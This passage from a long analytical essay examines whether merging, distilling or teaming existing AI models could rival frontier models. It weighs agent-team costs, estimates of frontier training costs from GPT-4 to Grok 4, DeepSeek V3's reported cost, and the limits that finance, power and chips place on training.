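| Two answers from each of the three, combined | 67.9 | 42.9 | 64.4 | 58.4 |
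| Each question sent to its specialist | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 | 61.7 |
| Six answers from the right specialist, combined by it | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 | 63.8 |

Mixing all three worked better than relying on one, and sending each question to the right specialist worked better still. This supports the patchwork hypothesis, which is mostly about sending tasks to the right agent. However, the gain is mostly in breadth, as with a distilled student. The comparison also assumes that the system always picks the right specialist. That is easy with three separate exams but harder with a case like the faulty insulin pump, which involves medicine, code and law at once.

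Li and colleagues built a test with questions from all three subjects, which should have favoured mixing models. The best two mixtures beat a single model used repeatedly by only 0.17 and 0.35 per cent.

Kim and colleagues got similar results when they mixed models in 13 groups that searched for information online. Mixed groups with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse, on average, than groups made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed groups that debated as equals did 2 points better, and the stronger member seemed to account for most of that gain. In one of the exceptions, a weak Anthropic model directing stronger ones succeeded 42 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when every member was strong.

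Most of these mixtures combined stronger and weaker general models. The scenario involves teams of models with different specialist training, which Kim and colleagues say still need study. A model could gain much more from working with one that has different expertise than with a slightly weaker one that has the same expertise.

On the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, a new model quickly overtook a combination of existing ones. Each puzzle gives a few examples of an unfamiliar visual rule, which the system has to work out and apply. On 3 February 2026, a system by the developer Johan Land took the lead with 72.9 per cent. It was built around OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and pooled many approaches to each puzzle. Nine days later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent. Deep Think also explores several lines of reasoning at once, so the result doesn't show that a single attempt beats many. It does suggest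 that developers can outperform existing models for a while by combining them, without training a new one, until someone releases a better model, which can then be used in the next combination.

### What a group costs to run

In experiments by Kim and colleagues, one agent took about 7 turns to finish a task. Agents working separately took a total of 11, groups that debated or had a coordinator took 26 to 28, and groups that did both took 44. The groups therefore needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as one agent. Kim and colleagues also report that one agent achieved 1.6 to 5 times as many successes as the groups for the same number of tokens. The turn counts are probably more reliable, because the researchers also say that every system had the same token budget, which is hard to reconcile with some of their token figures.

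They also cite Anthropic's figure of 15 times as many tokens, which compares a group of research agents with an ordinary chat. A single agent used about four times as many as a chat, so the group used nearly four times as many as one agent, which is within the range that Kim and colleagues measured.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked at how this changes with group size when agents build web applications. Up to about eight agents, each new member reduced token use per agent. Beyond that, use per agent rose again, and the group's total kept rising. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, which argued that adding programmers to a late project delays it further.

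Keeping the models separate also takes more memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which fits on two H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Three such specialists need six chips if they all have to be ready at once, whereas one merged or distilled model of the same size needs two. Much of the token use comes from agents having to put everything into words for each other. Kim and colleagues suggest that models might eventually pass their internal representations to each other directly, which could make larger groups practical.

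Running a group of models on a single job still takes very little compute compared with training. If a group of 70-billion-weight models used a million tokens on one hard problem, that would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the group could solve some four million such problems before it had used as much compute as Chinchilla's training. But a developer merges or distills models only once, while a group needs extra compute every time someone uses it. The extra compute matters little to somebody with a few very important questions but a lot to a company that answers hundreds of millions of requests a day.

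## What it costs to train a frontier model

Merging, distillation and teams of agents all start with trained models. The rebuttal's first premise is that the cost of training will keep the number of frontier models small. Published figures are hard to compare because people use "training cost" to mean several different things. For GPT-4, the highest figure is 20 times the lowest.

### Four prices for GPT-4

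Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, made the most thorough public estimates. Most of them work at Epoch AI, and the rest at Stanford University. Stanford's annual AI Index has priced many of the same models by a simpler method, and the blog Smart AI Trends (2026) quotes its figure for GPT-4. Between them they give four prices:

| Price | What it includes | GPT-4 |
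|---|---|---|
| Write-off cost | The value that the hardware lost during the final training run, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Rental cost | The final training run at cloud companies' prices | $78 million |
| Development hardware | The value that the hardware lost during experiments, failed runs and the final run | $90 million |
| Cluster price | Buying all the chips, servers and network equipment | $800 million |

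The write-off cost is much lower than the cluster price because the developer still has the cluster after the run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose value as newer ones offer more performance for the money, so a chip is worth about 72 per cent of its original price after one year. Over a short period this comes to roughly 32 per cent of its current value per year:

write-off cost ≈ value of the cluster at the start × 0.32 × length of the run in years + electricity

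A hand calculation comes close to the GPT-4 figure. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. OpenAI has said training ended in August 2022, so it began about two years after the A100 came out. By then the $800 million cluster was worth about $420 million. A run of 95 days is 0.26 years, and 420 × 0.32 × 0.26 is about $35 million. Electricity brings the total close to $40 million.

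The rental cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the price per chip-hour. The run used 25,000 chips for 95 days, or 57 million chip-hours, so $78 million works out at about $1.37 an hour, compared with $0.70 for the write-off cost. Rent also has to cover the building, the cloud company's staff, the hours when nobody rents the chips, and a profit. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on rental prices were about twice as high on average. They think this overstates what big developers pay, since those companies usually own their chips or have private deals.

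None of the four prices includes salaries. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in most detail, research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost, and hardware for 47 to 64 per cent. If those shares hold for GPT-4, $90 million of hardware implies a total of roughly $140 million to $190 million. When asked in April 2023 whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had cost more. He didn't say which costs he was counting, but his answer fits the development total much better than the write-off cost.

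The write-off cost is the best measure of what one training run uses up. The cluster price is a better guide to who can afford to train a frontier model at all, because the developer needs the whole cluster at once, whether it buys the cluster or finds an owner willing to rent it out.

### The record from GPT-3 to Grok 4

Epoch AI has kept its estimates of write-off costs up to date, in 2023 dollars. The rental costs here come from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AI Index:

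| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Write-off cost | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | $4.3 million |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | $78 million |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | $191 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | $170 million |
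| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | no estimate |

Mixing the two columns gives a very misleading trend. Write-off cost fell in the nine months between GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but comparing GPT-4's write-off cost with Gemini Ultra's rental cost makes the price of a frontier model appear to have risen almost fivefold.

The cost of training Gemini Ultra is hard to estimate because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and doesn't sell them, so they have no market price. Cottier and colleagues made two estimates for each type of TPU. For the TPU v4, they estimated a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and a price of about $12,100 for an equivalent Nvidia chip, then used the geometric mean, about $5,200. Using the higher figure instead would more than double the estimated cost of the chips. Google also pays less for its computing than companies that buy from Nvidia, so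 two developers can train equally large models at very different cost.

Epoch's cost table has no entries for 2026 models, and there seems to be no independent public estimate of the training compute for the closed frontier models released that year. To calculate it, outsiders need to know either how many chips the developer used and for how long, or how many weights the model has and how many tokens it was trained on. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the number of weights, the amount of data or the length of training for several of their largest models. Researchers can sometimes estimate compute indirectly, for instance by comparing a model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know, but this is much less reliable.

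### The 2.4-times trend and the billion-dollar run

To measure how fast costs were growing, Cottier and colleagues selected 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. They fitted a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of the models' write-off costs against their release dates. The line rose by 0.38 a year, which means that costs multiplied by about 2.4 each year and doubled about every nine months.

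The 90 per cent confidence interval for the growth in cost is 2.0 to 2.9 times a year. Using rental prices gave an estimate of 2.5, and leaving out the models trained on Google's chips gave about 3. Individual models are often far from the trend line, which explains only 58 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of cost. The line is therefore a better guide to how costs grow over several years than to the cost of training any particular model.

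The forecast starts from GPT-4, the most expensive model in the study:

cost after t years = $40 million × 2.4^t

This gives a training cost of $96 million in March 2024, $230 million in March 2025 and about $550 million in March 2026. The cost passes $1 billion in November 2026, which is why Cottier and colleagues predicted billion-dollar runs by the start of 2027. If the cost grew 2.9 times a year, it would pass $1 billion in March 2026, and if it grew 2.0 times a year, in November 2027.

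So far the forecast looks a little low, if anything. When Grok 4 came out, 2.3 years after GPT-4, the formula gave about $300 million, while Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is $500 million. If costs kept growing from there by a factor of 2.4 a year, the most expensive run would have passed $1 billion around April 2026. Nobody outside the companies has shown that this happened. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost in Epoch's data, which was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. But the chart can only include models whose cost somebody has estimated, so a billion-dollar run may well have taken place without appearing in it.

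Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster growth rate for training costs, 3.5 times a year. The page doesn't explain the difference, but the newer figure may describe language models in recent years, whereas the rate of 2.4 covers models of all kinds since 2016. The page also reports that the compute used for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives 3.4, close to the newer figure. At 3.5 times a year, GPT-4's $40 million would have become about $730 million by the time of Grok 4, so the estimate of Grok 4's actual cost falls between the two trends.

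A newer, more capable model doesn't always cost more to train. Epoch estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5, though better than GPT-4.5, had probably taken less training compute. OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 about six months before GPT-5. It had found that reinforcement learning on a smaller model, a stage that had previously taken only a small part of the compute, gave more improvement per dollar than a still larger pre-training run. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary, because developers can scale up reinforcement learning too, and thought training compute would probably rise again with GPT-6.

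### Amodei's forecasts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecasts of much larger runs. In April 2024 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and would come out later that year or early the next. He expected costs to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. In another interview that summer he mentioned runs of $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027. In November he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that models might cost more than $10 billion in 2026, and that developers hoped to build $100 billion clusters by 2027.

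These forecasts seem to have been too high, or at least too early, for the write-off cost of one run. The highest public estimate is still only half the $1 billion forecast, for a model released in July 2025. Anthropic's accounts also make the $1 billion figure look unlikely for its 2024 models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as the year before. That puts 2024 spending at roughly $2.4 billion, and a single $1 billion run would have taken about 40 per cent of it. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model for much of 2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

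The forecasts look more accurate as predictions of cluster prices. A one-gigawatt AI data centre needs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and the largest sites are now approaching that size. The $38 billion includes the building and power equipment, which GPT-4's $800 million doesn't. So developers have access to sites that cost well over $10 billion, but not yet to a finished one that cost $100 billion. Amodei moved from the price of models to the price of clusters in the same answer to Fridman, so he may not have been distinguishing between them.

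The money for a much larger run exists. If a developer used a whole one-gigawatt site for three months, and everything in it lost value at Cottier and colleagues' rate, the run would cost about $38 billion × 0.32 × 0.25, or $3 billion. That is somewhat too high, since buildings lose value more slowly than chips. Even so, a billion-dollar run would need only part of the site. This estimate doesn't show whether developers can keep paying for this growth.

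### How much goes on experiments

Frontier developers spend more on compute than their final training runs cost. Before a final run, researchers train many smaller models to test designs, data and settings, and some larger attempts fail. Cottier and colleagues estimated that this work, together with fine-tuning and testing, brought total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. They based the range on models from 2020 to 2022, such as GPT-3 and BLOOM, and on Meta's data centres.

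The proportion has probably risen since. Epoch AI concluded from press reports on OpenAI's spending that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or serving users (Epoch AI, *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*).

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives firmer figures, although it doesn't separate experiments from final runs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026:

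| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude (at most) | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $5.93 billion | 66% |

A run as expensive as Grok 4's would account for about 8 per cent of the $5.93 billion. A $10 billion run would have cost more than everything in the table. Epoch reports that Anthropic's compute spending then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, from $433 million in all of 2023.

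OpenAI's budget is even larger. It committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*. Instapundit's blog post *HEY, BIG SPENDER* quotes an unnamed press report that the company expects to spend just over $25 billion on training models that year. A company could spend that much without any single run costing even $1 billion, so the figure does not confirm Amodei's forecasts.

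The rebuttal's first premise is stronger than the table of training runs suggests, because a company that wants to stay at the frontier also has to pay for failed experiments. But the cost of experiments also makes the first model of a given quality much more expensive than the second. Once a developer publishes a design that works, others can copy it and skip most of the experiments.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

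DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported that training it cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek never claimed that a frontier model could be developed from scratch for under $6 million, though many people took the figure to mean that.

The figure is a rental cost. DeepSeek multiplied the chip-hours by an assumed price of $2 an hour for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market:

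- pre-training: 2.664 million hours
- training the model to handle longer texts: 119,000 hours
- post-training: 5,000 hours

The total is 2.788 million hours, and doubling it gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so pre-training took about 54 days.

DeepSeek stated that this estimate left out its earlier research and its experiments on designs, methods and data. The estimate covers only the cost of chip-hours, so it also leaves out salaries and the work of collecting data. The 5,000 chip-hours of post-training don't include training the R1 model that V3 learned its reasoning from.

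Buying the chips would have cost far more. GPT-4's cluster cost about $32,000 per chip. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost about $66 million, and H800s were probably more expensive. DeepSeek also had other clusters. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total, though DeepSeek hasn't confirmed this.

V3's cost should be compared with GPT-4's rental cost of $78 million, which is 14 times as much. Most of the difference comes from using less compute. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, this took 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around a sixth of GPT-4's total. Each dollar of rent also bought a little over twice as many FLOP, because V3 trained on newer chips and did much of the arithmetic with less precise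 numbers.

So the $5.6 million figure is believable, and it shows that a company with a good design and experienced staff can do the final training run of a strong model very cheaply. V3 was clearly better than the original GPT-4, the best model in the world 21 months earlier. But someone with $5.6 million and no earlier research couldn't have made V3.

### Old capabilities get cheaper

Matching last year's best model gets cheaper even as the cost of training the best model rises. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly as good as American models 7 to 10 months older, and that its low cost was about what one should expect, because the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold every year.

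Research on algorithms supports his figure. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a fall by a factor of 2.8 a year. Chips also get cheaper, by a factor of 1.49 a year on Epoch's estimate, so the combined fall in cost is by a factor of 4.2 a year. But the halving time could be between 5 and 14 months, which would put the combined factor between 2.7 and 7.9. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 give a similar result, since the rental cost of training fell fourteenfold over the 21 months between them, or by a factor of about 4.5 a year. This slightly understates the change because V3 was the better model.

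In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main improvements of the past decade on small models and found that these explained only a small part of the estimated gain in efficiency. They concluded that much of the gain came from changes such as the move to transformers, which save more compute the larger the model is. If they are right, developers with large budgets have benefited much more than people who train small models.

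The steepest published price declines are for running models, though people often quote them as if they applied to training. IBTimes Singapore's *AI Inference Costs Redefine Enterprise Budgets* reports that the 2025 AI Index found the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance, while its *How persistent is the inference cost burden* uses a more cautious 5- to 10-fold.

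| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to train to a fixed level | 2.8 times |
| The same, with cheaper chips | Cost to train to a fixed level | about 4 times |
| Amodei | Cost to train to a fixed level | about 4 times |
| GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3 | Rental cost of the final run | 4.5 times |
| Epoch AI, cautious figure | Cost of running a model at a fixed level | 5 to 10 times |
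| AI Index 2025 | Price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 | 19 times |
| Epoch AI, by test | Price of using a model at a fixed level | 9 to 900 times |

Running costs fall faster than training costs partly because developers can put more effort into training a smaller model. If a model with 10 billion weights learns to do what previously took 100 billion, each answer takes a tenth of the compute. But to reach that level, the small model may need far more training tokens than usual or a large teacher model to distil from, so its training cost doesn't fall nearly as much.

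Prices also reflect profit margins and discounts, so they can drop without any improvement in the technology. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, which the company attributed to "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency". Customers can't tell how much of the reduction came from each.

Estimates of how fast costs are falling also depend on the choice of test. Stanford HAI describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 family as comparable on several tests to Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many weights. On one of those tests, a mathematics contest for school students, the OLMo 3 model scored 78.1 per cent and Grok 4 scored 92.7. Those scores are not very close, and a mathematics contest doesn't measure how much a model knows about medicine or law, where extra weights should help most. Epoch similarly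 says that distilled models do unusually well on standard tests and seem less reliable elsewhere. The cost of matching an older model at everything is therefore probably falling more slowly than the cost of matching its test scores.

Even a fourfold yearly fall from GPT-4's write-off cost of $40 million would have brought the cost of training an equally capable model down to about $600,000 by March 2026. By then the 2.4-times trend had raised the cost of a frontier run to about $550 million. So the rebuttal's first premise is reasonable for the best models at any given time, but not for models of a fixed level of ability, which more and more organisations can afford to train. Many people don't even need to train one. Epoch judged in 2025 that whatever frontier models could do would probably be widely available within a year, in open models that run on a personal computer.

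## Does the cost rule out combining models?

The cost objection is much stronger against training a set of new frontier models to combine than against combining models that already exist. The most important comparison is with spending the same money on one larger model, because nobody would bother to combine models if one ordinary training run gave the same result.

### Models that already exist

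If the models already exist, somebody has already paid to train them. Grok 4's training run cost about $500 million, and that money is spent whether or not anyone combines Grok 4 with another model. The only new expense is combining the models, which is cheap. Merging or distilling a few specialists takes less than a thousandth of the compute used to train Chinchilla, and models that work together unmerged need no further training.

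So the rebuttal's second premise is wrong in this case, because combining the models doesn't take compute on a scale similar to training. Distillation still needs a good base model as the student, and a free open one will start somewhat behind the closed frontier models used as teachers.

### Training many models in order to combine them

The cost objection works much better here. Ten runs at Grok 4's price would cost about $5 billion, and a developer would need ten clusters to do them all at once. With one cluster and runs of about 100 days, the series would take nearly three years, and the earliest models would be out of date by the end. (The developer would save something on experiments, because it would only have to pay once for the research behind the design.)

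But a developer could make a thousand specialists without training a thousand frontier models. The chemistry expert in Wang and colleagues' merging study took about a two-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, so a thousand experts like it would take about half as much compute as Chinchilla. Because they would all start from the same base model, they would share most of their general knowledge and blind spots. The cost objection fully applies only if the scenario needs models that learned separately from the beginning.

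Competition has already produced several separately trained models. Epoch AI counts five developers at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Each trains its own models for its own reasons, so nobody has to pay for all of them.

### One larger model for the same compute

Suppose a developer has enough compute for ten models the size of Chinchilla. It could train ten and merge them, or do one run with ten times the compute. In 2022 DeepMind fitted a formula to its Chinchilla experiments that allows a rough comparison:

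loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training text, because no model can predict every next word. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little text.

If each of the ten models trained on different text and the merge lost nothing, the merged model would perform like a single 70-billion-weight model trained on all the text.

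| | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.937 |
| Perfect merge of ten | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.859 |
| One run, 3.16 times larger in both | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.865 |

Both options give a loss of about 1.86. Researchers have since corrected DeepMind's fit, so these losses are only illustrative, and the 0.006 gap between them isn't meaningful. Whatever the exact constants, a perfect merge can't beat the best single run on the same budget. By assumption, the merge is as good as one 70-billion-weight model trained on all 14 trillion tokens, and the developer could train that model with the same compute. Real merges do worse, because the remaining gain from averaging shrinks as 1/k.

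So the second premise is wrong about the combining step but close to right about the whole project, because to get the benefit of ten times the training compute, somebody has to supply that much compute, either in one run or in ten.

Compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Merging ten frontier models without any loss would therefore put a developer about a year and a half ahead of the trend. That would be a big commercial advantage, but the formula gives no reason to expect a sudden jump to superintelligence.

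### Whether money is the limit

The largest technology companies can afford far more than any known training run has cost. The commentator Charles Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. In that quarter, they spent the cost of Grok 4's training run about every five hours. The four companies' forecasts for the whole year total $720 billion to $740 billion, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

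That comparison makes training look cheaper than it is. Capital spending pays for hardware and buildings that last for years, and much of it has nothing to do with training, whereas Grok 4's $500 million is only the write-off cost of one run. Whole sites are a fairer measure. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, so $730 billion would pay for about 19. Ten of them, enough for ten very large runs at once, would take about half of the four companies' capital spending for 2026. Training many models at the largest scale would therefore strain even these companies, though a single run wouldn't.

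Developers' revenue has also grown quickly. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Grok 4's run would have cost less than three days of that revenue. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

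Research compute has also become easier for Anthropic to pay for. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* puts the company's training costs in 2025 at $4.1 billion, or 91 per cent of its $4.5 billion revenue. In the first half of 2026, it spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. Its revenue for those six months was $16.3 billion, calculated by subtracting the third quarter from the nine-month total in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), so the share fell to about 36 per cent. The two figures don't cover exactly the same costs, but the drop is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

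There are also signs of financial strain. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* ("Tech giants lost $900 billion in market value because of AI"), which relays a Financial Times report, says that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent about $45 billion more than they took in that quarter. A year earlier they had $36 billion left over. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute. The total is 13 times its current annualized revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue didn't grow for two months and that its quarterly performance was almost 20 per cent below its own projections.

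Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That view gained support in November, when Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by listing its shares (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* looks further ahead and argues that funding can't keep growing at this pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a "transformative commercial success" by then. Without that success, it argues, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050. The two views are compatible. Money restricts frontier training to a handful of companies, but it probably won't stop those companies in the next two or three years.

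### Power, chips and memory

Developers with money can't always buy compute when they want it. Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss came mainly from compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than its long-term contracts. Microsoft cut its 2026 capital spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. Serving users also takes up chips that developers could use for training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

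In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* made a detailed attempt to find where physical limits would stop the growth of training runs. Apart from data, it examined these:

| Limit | Supply assumed for 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
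| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays inside the computation | Modern chips and networks | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and 400 times Grok 4's. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips.

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP uses 5,000 times as much compute as Llama's. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or around 6 gigawatts.

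Epoch's later work is mostly consistent with this. Epoch AI's summary of its white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute forecasts that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an April 2025 projection that the leading supercomputer in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still describes growth on the current trend as feasible, and lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

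Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth in compute will slow because larger sites take longer to build. xAI built its first Colossus cluster, of about 300 megawatts, in 122 days, but a site of over a gigawatt usually takes years. Meta's Hyperion, for example, was expected to take four or five years. So far the slowdown hasn't appeared at the largest sites. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *AI scaling*, reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

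Chip supply is growing more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the main shortages in 2025 were of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data, and of the advanced packaging that joins the two, rather than of processors themselves.

The largest developers can grow faster than the chip supply for a while by taking a bigger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic would roughly quadruple theirs in 2026. If all three kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, their share would rise 1.6-fold each year, from about 25 per cent in 2025 to 40 per cent in 2026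 and 64 per cent in 2027. In 2028 they would need slightly more compute than exists. Their growth therefore has to slow within about three years, unless chip production speeds up.

If the largest training run grew fourfold a year, starting from Grok 4, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029. At 2.5 times a year, it would take until early 2032.

Some people think these limits matter less than they appear to. *But won’t we run out of data*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a human runs on about 100 watts, so general intelligence doesn't inherently need gigawatts. That is a good argument that much more efficient AI is possible, but it doesn't indicate when anyone will learn how to build it.

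### How long a run can last

A developer short of chips could also train for longer, but chips and algorithms keep improving, so a long run falls behind newer ones. Suppose that each year's improvements let a developer train to the same level for 4.2 times less money, and that a run has to keep the chips and methods it started with. For a model due on a fixed date, a run that lasts T years then achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

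T × 4.2^(−T)

This is greatest when T = 1 / ln 4.2, or about 0.7 years. A two-year run would achieve less than half as much as a 0.7-year run. Epoch similarly assumed runs of two to nine months and thought they were unlikely to exceed a year.

There is also a limit on how much computation fits into that time. Training happens in steps, and each must pass through all the model's layers before the next can begin. Developers can process more text per step, but beyond a certain point the extra text improves each step very little. The last row of the table comes from this limit.

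Combining models has an advantage here, because ten separate runs can happen at the same time in ten places, each with its own power supply, and none has to wait for the others. If a single run had reached the limit set by these delays, developers could keep using more compute by training more models and combining them. But that limit is well above the limits on power and chips, so it is unlikely to matter this decade. Combining models also isn't necessary to get around a power shortage at one site, since developers can train a single model across several, and it doesn't help with a worldwide chip shortage, which affects ten small runs as much as one large one.

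### Who holds the weights

AI developers are best placed to combine models. Each has its own base models and specialist models, and several already merge or distil them. But no developer is known to hold the weights of several rivals' closed frontier models.

Everyone else depends on open models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A combination of open models would have to close this gap to overtake the frontier. A perfect merge of ten independently trained models would more than close it, since by the Chinchilla arithmetic it is worth 17 months of growth in compute. But nobody knows how to make a perfect merge, and combining experts that share an open base gains much less.

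The supply of strong open models could also shrink. Many of them come from Chinese companies. According to Epoch AI, the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If training costs keep rising, these companies may find it harder to keep up, or to justify giving their models away.

Rival developers have good reasons not to pool their models' weights. A frontier model is its developer's main product, and sharing it would bring little immediate benefit because no published method can usefully average two unrelated models of that size. Developers don't even want competitors to train models on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic has been working to limit distillation, even though the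 customers who do it pay Anthropic.

Rising costs could eventually force rival developers to merge. A forum post titled *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?* predicted that only two or three major players might remain within two years, because scale mattered more than any company's private methods. A commenter replied that a single training system might cost $200 billion to $1 trillion by 2027 to 2029, but that a company successful enough to consider spending $200 billion might be able to raise the money alone. Anthropic's share sale fits the commenter's view better so far. If two developers did merge, the new company would have both sets of weights and could at least distil both models into one. But it would also have both computing budgets, and based on the Chinchilla comparison, it would have no reason to train separate models and merge them when it could do one larger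 run.

### How EU rules count combined compute

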